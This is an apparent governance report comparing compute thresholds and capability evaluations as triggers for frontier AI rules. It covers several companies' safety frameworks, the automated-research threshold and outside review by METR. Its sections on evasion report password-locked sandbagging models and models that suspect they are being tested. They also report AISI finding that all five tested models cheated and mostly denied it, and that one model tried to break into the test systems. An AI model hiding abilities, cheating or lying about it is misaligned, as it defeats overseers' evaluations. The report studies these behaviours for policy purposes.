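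log 4 ÷ log 9 ≈ 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months

If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) a year, and the interval would shorten to about 3.8 months.

Efficiency is hard to measure because a developer can't count it as it counts operations, and has to infer it from how well its models perform. Effective compute therefore combines a process-based measure with a behaviour-based one, and an outsider would find it much harder to check than a count of operations. Its advantage was that it gave a definite number. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Whether a model meets that description is largely a matter of judgement.

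### How the frameworks have changed

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, loosening it considerably. It had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to taking the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI thinks it is better on balance for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave promises in place that it won't keep.

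Anthropic did retain a conditional promise to delay development. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise doesn't apply in a close race.

Other parts of the policy became stricter. The Risk Reports must cover the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff use. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

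Anthropic also reworded its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In April the threshold covered a model that could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support. Anthropic admitted that, read very literally, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making such a team more productive. By July the threshold required a model that could replace scarce experts, of whom there might be only hundreds worldwide. The new wording is closer to the danger Anthropic had in mind, but the company raised the threshold after its models had arguably met the old wording.

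OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model rated Critical could open up entirely new routes, and needs them during development too. The framework tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, but no longer tracks persuasion. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

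Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets an "alert threshold" below each one so that tests can detect when a model is approaching it. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation. If both companies tested equally persuasive models, only Google DeepMind would have a threshold for that ability.

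### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up research, which could bring every other danger sooner. The company will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, or is expected to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Because Anthropic only has to expect the doubling, the second condition can apply before anyone has built a dangerous model.

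Much of the public evidence comes from METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low for models up to Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence.

In its public August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

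METR then made its own estimate that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone with access only to public models would therefore have seen less acceleration.

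The measurement is too uncertain to show whether a company is above or below a threshold of exactly two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving a personal view. On 10 November Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. These judgments are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about where the company was heading.

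Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, fund ambitious security projects, improve its tests for jailbreaks, and publish Risk Reports with outside review. The policy recommends much more for the industry, such as protection against malicious insiders, including the chief executive, but Anthropic does not guarantee that it will meet those recommendations if other companies do not.

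### Companies as judges of their own models

The obvious objection to these frameworks is that the same company writes the threshold, designs the tests, interprets the results and can change the policy. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, published in May 2025 as news of Opus 4's safeguards came out, stresses that the US had no binding rules to back up such promises. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company may have had good reasons, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before the release.

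Companies can reply that nobody knew in 2023 how to write a good threshold, and that a policy fixed then would now require the wrong tests. They also know more about their models than any regulator does. These are good reasons to let companies write and revise frameworks, but they aren't evidence that a company will judge itself fairly when a release is worth billions of dollars.

Outside evaluators partly address this problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and that the company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators should see the private evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace, according to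 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The terms have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, and Anthropic could redact or veto that review, though it did neither. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic can't veto a report but can still require redactions, which can be extensive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

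Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small, and that the company can take away any authority METR has. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for financial auditors. METR took no payment for its November assessment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks.

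METR has shown it will disagree with Anthropic in public. It called the evidence in one report inadequate and suggested that Anthropic had overlooked a crossed threshold in another, five days before Anthropic declared the threshold met. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because the outside reviewer can only publish its objections. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what to do about the model.

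## Which kind of trigger is harder to evade

A developer evades a trigger when it changes how it builds, tests or reports on a model to keep the model outside a rule. Many models fall outside a rule for other reasons. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases considerably fewer. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. California's law therefore wouldn't count these models as frontier models, although some of them had pushed the frontier forward. There is no public sign that Anthropic limited their training compute to avoid the law, and any company would like to train good models cheaply.

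A regulator can't tell from the number alone whether a developer deliberately kept a model below the threshold, but the remedy depends on the answer. If capable models fall below the threshold by accident, it is in the wrong place. If developers are deliberately keeping models below it, moving it won't help much, and the regulator needs tighter definitions and better audits.

Low test scores are just as ambiguous. The developer may have tested badly on purpose, or an honest test may have failed to work.

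### Choosing which operations to count

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. A developer under a loosely worded rule could choose that reading. Suppose it uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations in pretraining and 0.3 × 10^26 in reinforcement learning:

both stages: 0.9 × 10^26 + 0.3 × 10^26 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

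pretraining only: 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP

California counts both stages, so the model is 20% above the state's threshold. Under a rule with the same threshold that counted only pretraining, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, it would be 10% below.

The developer might originally have planned 1.1 × 10^26 operations of pretraining and 0.1 × 10^26 of reinforcement learning, which would have put the model above the threshold under either rule. By moving 0.2 × 10^26 operations from pretraining to reinforcement learning, the developer avoids the narrower rule without reducing the total.

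The model might even improve. Epoch AI gives the example of R1-Zero, a DeepSeek model whose score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from about 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That training took only about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Heim and Koessler's argument that a developer can't cut compute without making its model worse therefore applies to total compute, but not to any single stage of training.

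A recent proposal for voluntary limits has a similar weakness. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. If loss were the only measure, a company could reach the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make its model more capable.

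Counting both stages closes this loophole but leaves others. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million left out the training of its teacher model, R1. They want developers to count everything a project uses, including the teacher models and abandoned versions that the EU leaves out.

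The broad count is harder to game but also harder to define, because a company's research feeds into many models and someone has to decide how much of it belongs to each. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will stay unclear. They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that the rule doesn't discourage it, but this gives developers a reason to relabel ordinary training as safety work. They propose that developers justify each exemption and estimate in an itemised report that is open to audit.

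They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to bring a model under the law. Training text written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while text generated by a model is cheap but uses a lot. A developer can shift between the two to get below one threshold, but will find it harder to get below both. Under SB 1047, by contrast, a developer needed to get below only one.

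### Moving the work elsewhere

A developer can also improve a model's performance after training. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 does much better with tools, which add nothing to its training compute. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that rapid growth in the compute models use after release could undermine rules based on training compute. A company could stop training just below a threshold and have the model use more compute on each answer.

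The company pays for the extra work again with each answer, which would be very expensive for a free chatbot with a hundred million users. The expense matters less to a company that wants a model for a few very valuable jobs, such as its own AI research.

A developer can also evade a threshold by splitting the training run. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to breaking up a large bank transaction so that no single payment has to be reported. A developer could start training with one cloud company, then take the half-trained weights to another. It could also run parts of the job in several places at once, or disguise the job as something else, such as a weather simulation. Switching cloud companies is the easiest of these methods, since the training itself hardly changes.

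Seferis and Fist think regulators could probably detect all of these if cloud companies identify their customers, keep records of large jobs and share them. The companies already collect most of the necessary data, but the arrangements for sharing it are only partly in place. Sharing it between the United States, Europe and China would need an international agreement. Their method also relies on information from cloud companies, so it would be much less useful against a developer with its own data centres.

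Two firms can also split a training run openly, with one selling half-trained weights to the other, so that neither crosses the threshold by itself. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as a single developer. They also describe how a company could avoid the threshold alone if a law ignores the compute behind freely available models. It could publish its half-finished model, download it again and restart its compute count from zero. They do want to ignore the compute behind open models, but they suggest still counting it for any model the same developer released in, for example, the previous six months.

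Moving a training run abroad doesn't exempt a model from the EU's rules, which apply to models on the EU market wherever the developer trained them. But European officials would find it much harder to check the cloud bills or question the people who did the work if these were in another country.

### Lying about the total

The simplest way to evade a compute threshold is to report a false compute figure. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* says it is hard to imagine that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and also lie brazenly to the government, with a good chance of eventually getting caught. A large training run leaves behind chip orders and cloud and electricity bills, and its engineers know what they worked on. SB 53 legally protects some of those employees if they report violations.

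This is a good argument against secret training runs, at least for companies with customers and a reputation. It doesn't apply to moving work between stages or firms, which may not require lying. It is also weaker for small lies, because a developer that used 1.05 × 10^26 operations and reported 0.98 × 10^26 would have bills and staff consistent with either figure. The legal penalty can also be small relative to the cost of a run. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, while a run of 10^26 operations costs about $164 million at DeepSeek's rental price.

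*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log all its computing jobs, sort them by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would then verify them. Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat a basic version of this system, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if the pressure to cheat were strong.

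That would be impressively accurate, but the figure appears to describe how a company divides all its compute between uses such as research and serving customers. An audit of that kind could still miss a whole model. Imagine a company with a million chips running at the speed of DeepSeek's for a year, which is about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds:

10^6 × (3.4 × 10^14) × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP

Six per cent of that is about 6.4 × 10^26 operations, enough for six models at California's threshold. To check a single model, the auditor would have to trace the jobs that went into it. Dean and Larsen also warn that some errors can occur without explicit deception, for example when a company classifies capability research as something else or uses computers outside its own logs.

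### Making a model look weaker than it is

Capability evaluations are easier to evade than compute thresholds, at least when the developer runs the evaluations. The main reason is that training with less compute to stay under a threshold usually produces a worse model, while testing a model badly leaves it unchanged and saves the developer money.

Weak elicitation needn't involve a false statement. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt. A developer that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 5%. An attacker who can try 50 times, and whose attempts are independent, has a much better chance of at least one success:

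1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Both numbers are correct. The developer can pick the test conditions that suit it unless the rule specifies how many attempts, which tools and how much extra training testers must use.

A company can also choose which version of its model gets tested. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, in a public ranking where people vote on chatbots' answers. It came second, while the version Meta released came 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on the same ranking before the launch. Meta wanted to look better, and no legal duty depended on the result, but a company can use the same method to pick its weakest variant for a regulator's test.

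Developers can also train a model to fail tests if they know the questions in advance. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, as does giving inspectors access to the model's weights. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good answers was often enough to restore the hidden abilities without the password. Inspectors who can only send questions to a model can't fine-tune it.

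Finally, a developer can keep results to itself or avoid an outside test. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. A voluntary test therefore can't work as a trigger for a developer that would rather not take it, though skipping this one doesn't prove that Anthropic had anything to hide.

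Redactions are less of a problem if readers know about them. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR kept the right to disclose that the company had removed evidence and whether the findings depended on it.

### When an honest test gives the wrong answer

Evaluations can be badly wrong even without any evasion. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most wouldn't admit it when asked. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitoring may have missed some cases.

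Cheating that testers don't notice makes a model look more skilled at the task than it is, so it could bring a harmless model under a rule. But the cheating can also be more worrying than the score. In one test, which AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. A failing grade on that task would not have shown the model's hacking skill or its willingness to break out.

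Other errors make models look safer. Models now often suspect that they are being tested. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) also finds that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure. If honest tests often disagree, a dishonest developer can choose a convenient result and blame the rest on noise.

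### French firms and Volkswagen's diesels

Older regulations show how companies respond to both kinds of trigger. An employee threshold is a reasonable comparison for a compute threshold, since both measure the size of an input rather than harm. French firms with 50 or more employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, counted 416 French manufacturing firms with exactly 49 employees but only 160 with 50.

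Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, compared different official records of the same firms and concluded that much of the clustering came from firms that kept the extra workers but declared fewer. Some other firms probably did stop hiring. The researchers could detect the under-reporting because firms also had to report their payrolls for other purposes. An AI developer's cloud bills could provide a similar check.

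This evidence suggests that companies near a threshold may misreport slightly to stay below it. AI regulators would struggle to detect this from the distribution of reported figures. With thousands of firms, a gap between 49 and 50 is easy to see in a chart, but only a few developers train models anywhere near 10^26 operations, so two or three models just below the threshold could easily be a coincidence.

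A product can evade a behaviour test by detecting the test and behaving differently during it. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

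Regulators missed this for years because they kept using a test that Volkswagen knew in advance. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. Volkswagen gave up almost no performance by evading the test, whereas a French firm that actually stayed at 49 employees gave up some growth.

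The case also weakens Transformer's argument that a rich company is unlikely to risk such a lie. Volkswagen had a famous brand, billions of dollars at stake and engineers who knew about the software, but it still deceived regulators for about six years. In 2017 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

### Who is evading and what inspectors can see

No AI developer is publicly known to have deliberately kept a model under a compute threshold. This is only mildly reassuring, because the thresholds are new and a shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning to avoid them would look like ordinary engineering. The clearest documented case in the industry of designing a product to stay under a threshold is Nvidia's A800 chip. In 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then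 made the A800, a version of its A100 for China that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. This was legal and openly announced, and the US rewrote the rule a year later to cover the A800.

Large AI companies with lawyers, investors and many customers seem most likely to behave like Nvidia, by reading the definition closely and designing around it. A compute threshold with a broad count is harder for them to evade than a test they run themselves. If the law counts every stage, they gain little by shifting work between stages, and their computing bills provide a second record of the total. A threshold with a narrow count loses most of this advantage.

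A company willing to break the law has more ways to evade either trigger. It could understate its compute by a few per cent with little risk, or weaken its evaluations with even less. Hiding a training run completely would require separate chips and loyal staff, which a government could arrange more easily than a startup. No trigger works on a model that regulators don't know exists. Once such a model is in use, though, outsiders can test what it does without knowing how much compute was used to train it.

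Modifying an existing model for a few thousand dollars doesn't trigger a compute threshold, and a capability test catches the modified model only if someone finds it.

The answer therefore also depends on what inspectors can access. If they have only a developer's paperwork, compute is the safer measure, because they can check the reported total against cloud bills and chip orders but have no similar records for checking a reported test score. If they have the model's weights, enough time and people skilled at drawing out its abilities, their own tests are harder to evade than a compute threshold, because a developer can hide how much compute it used more easily than it can hide a skill from someone free to retrain the model. The AI Office has the legal power to run such tests but few people to run them.

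## Which kind of trigger goes out of date sooner

A trigger can also fail without anyone evading it, because models and training methods change while the rule stays the same. Tests go out of date first, since a set of tasks that separates strong models from weak ones can stop doing so within a year. A compute threshold goes out of date more slowly, as it covers more and more ordinary models while capable ones fall below it. It also tends to stay in force long after it is out of date, because only legislators or regulators can change it.

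### The growing number of models above 10^25

The largest training run of 2023, for Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 operations. The EU's threshold was therefore a fifth of the largest run when negotiators agreed on the AI Act that December. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the growth in training compute at four to five times a year. At fourfold growth, the largest run three years later would take:

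5 × 10^25 × 4^3 = 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP

The threshold would then be about a three-hundredth of the largest run, and a company far behind the leaders could still cross it.

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will be trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. They expect the total compute that developers use for AI to grow about 4.1 times a year, and assume that 30% to 40% of it goes into training models for release. They divide that share among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023, when models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much compute in total, so there were about as many large models as small ones. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year will be within a factor of ten of the largest. As the largest training runs grow, models below that top group also begin to cross 10^25, so each year adds more than the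 year before.

The forecast for the end of 2028 is between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, with 90% confidence and a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the range is 45 to 148, with a median of 81.

This forecast is hard to check against what has happened since. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 in April 2025. Steady percentage growth from there to 165 would give nearly 50 by May 2026. The two second-hand counts from that spring were 12 and "above 30". The count of 12 is below the previous year's, so it must use a narrower definition, and "above 30" has no upper limit. All these numbers depend on outside estimates of compute. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that such estimates have typically been too high for Claude models, so the true count may be lower.

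The number of models the EU has to supervise also differs from the number above the threshold. Some Chinese models never reach the European market, and the rules may not cover image and video generators, but companies that heavily modify someone else's model could add to the total. Even so, 165 models would be more than four for each of the 36 people in the AI Office unit that evaluates them.

Crossing the threshold also gets cheaper. Kumar and Manning use an estimate that AI chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. If chip rental prices stayed the same, a run of 10^25 operations that costs $16 million today would cost about $3.7 million in three years. The threshold would then affect companies that legislators never considered leading developers.

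### Capable models below the line

Better training methods cause the opposite failure. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 operations three years earlier with:

10^26 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

That is a twentieth of the EU's threshold. At DeepSeek's rental price, the cost would fall from $164 million to under $800,000. The computation needed for the same ability would fall from 10^26 operations to 10^25 in about 15 months.

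This calculation assumes that the sixfold rate holds for three years. At a threefold rate, which Anthropic uses as an example in its policy, the new model would need 3.7 × 10^24 operations, eight times as many as at the sixfold rate but still below the EU's threshold. The calculation also assumes that every developer knows the best methods, although companies keep many of them secret, and that efficiency gains on general benchmarks carry over to the abilities that worry regulators.

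The most doubtful assumption is that improvements work equally well at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Applying the gain measured on large runs to a small one would overstate the improvement. The figure of 5 × 10^23 is therefore probably too low for a developer working at that scale, though how much too low is unclear.

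Regulators can't fix both failures by moving the number. To keep catching models of the same ability, they would have to divide the threshold by six every year. To keep catching roughly the same number of models, they would have to raise it along with the largest training runs, by a factor of four or five. Starting from 10^26, the two corrections would give very different thresholds after a single year:

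same ability: 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP

same number of models: 10^26 × 4.5 = 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If legislators worry about a particular danger, such as help with known biological weapons, the threshold should fall, since the existence of better models doesn't reduce that danger. If they mainly want an early look at abilities nobody has seen before, it should rise with the leading models.

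### Anthropic's disclosure

Until December 2026, the public had to rely mostly on estimates of training compute. Anthropic has provided rare evidence from a developer, stating that most of the Claude models it released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

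The statement does not specify which models exceeded the threshold. Replying to backslashN on LessWrong, Vladimir_Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded it without contradicting the statement. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that methods developed since then are roughly three times as efficient. If he is right, a model as good as Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations, so California's threshold would be only just out of date. He is an outsider, though, and had to revise his earlier guesses when Anthropic published its statement.

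"Considerably less" than 10^26 could mean 5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold, or 5 × 10^24, which is below it. If Anthropic's smaller models learned from its larger ones, neither California nor the EU would count the operations used to train the larger models toward the smaller models' totals.

The effect on California's law is limited, because a company that has trained even one model above 10^26 operations remains a frontier developer and, if it is large enough, must still publish a safety framework. But its duty to report an incident depends on which of its models was involved.

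### What a new number wouldn't fix

Epoch AI argues that developers now use a different mix of methods, and that how much capability each one adds is not well understood. It thinks legislators could deal with better pretraining alone by updating their thresholds from time to time.

When the EU drafted its law, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so the total was a reasonable guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI's first objection is that some operations now add more to ability than others. OpenAI's o1 improved from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems after a small amount of reasoning training. Epoch AI believes that using the same compute for more pretraining would hardly have changed the score. It also found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. That rate couldn't last long, because reasoning training would soon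 have made up most of the total.

Epoch AI's second objection is that the usual count of pretraining and post-training leaves out much of the relevant compute. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. More recently, Moonshot used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and marking schemes. A rule that counts the operations used to generate text doesn't clearly cover building these environments.

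The third objection is that a model can become more capable without further training, while its official compute stays the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, makes a Claude model a much better programmer by giving it access to outside tools and databases. The same model becomes more capable as such products improve.

Epoch AI doesn't conclude that legislators should abandon compute thresholds. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the most capable models will probably keep coming from the developers who spend the most on compute. But a threshold can identify those models only if the operations it counts are still the ones that matter for capability, so regulators would have to review which operations count as well as the number at which the threshold is set.

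Sara Hooker made an early version of this argument in a 2024 essay, when she led the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the essay. Its main evidence is that small models often beat larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the number of operations used in training also depends on the amount of text, and developers can train a small model on much more of it.

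The summary objected that the thresholds might miss present dangers because probably no existing model met them. Less than a year later, Kumar and Manning counted about 30 models above the EU's threshold. Hooker's broader point, that better methods would weaken the link between compute and ability, has held up much better.

### Pretraining loss as a replacement

A threshold could instead depend on how well a model has learned to predict text. During pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The pretraining loss is the average of this quantity over a test text:

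loss = −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a loss of 0.904 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. Perplexity is the same measurement on a different scale. A more efficient pretraining method lowers the loss without using more operations, so a loss threshold would catch improvements that a compute threshold misses.

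Pachocki (2026) proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies stay within common limits, based partly on loss, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting models to gain further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, though Pachocki doesn't know what those will be.

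Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining. Among his examples are three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their losses were nearly the same, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capability, which combines many tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists his figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
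|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The comparison is rough because, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes, Anthropic tested the models under different settings. But only a large error would explain a 15-point gap between two models with the same loss.

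OpenAI's data support Kaplan on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training. Anyone relying on a loss limit from 2023 would have missed almost all of this progress.

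The pattern reversed in early 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year and then began to fall by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A model would have taken 11 months to pass through Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one. Some of the acceleration may be an artefact, because OpenAI measured loss on a small set of its own code. If it is real, companies that agreed on a limit would have very little time to prepare for the next one.

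Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to a shared limit than they were. Measuring loss per character would solve that problem, but companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

A company could also make its loss look worse on purpose. Kaplan warns that changes to training can raise the measured loss without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would be bad at predicting ordinary text but could do almost any job. They still think perplexity limits would be better than nothing and could be part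 of a wider system.

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's overall ability, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last three measures depend on tests or judgements of what models do, so they would need regular replacement.

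### How tests wear out

A test becomes saturated when models score so high that their results no longer show which is better. For example, on the mathematics problems where o1 scored 95%, a better model could gain at most five points, and mistakes in the questions might account for some of those. A rule requiring extra safeguards for scores above 90% might have applied to one model in 2024 and to nearly every new one soon afterwards.

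Companies' safety frameworks often require showing that a model lacks a certain ability. A test that every model passes can't show this, so a company then needs harder tests or has to assume that the model is dangerous.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method meant to last longer than an ordinary benchmark. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task it would complete half the time. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model itself takes. Unlike a percentage score, the measure has no built-in maximum.

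METR's set of about 230 tasks had an upper limit, since none took a person more than 30 hours, according to its March note on modelling choices (METR, 2026). In late 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR didn't believe the upper figure, but it had too few long tasks to rule it out.

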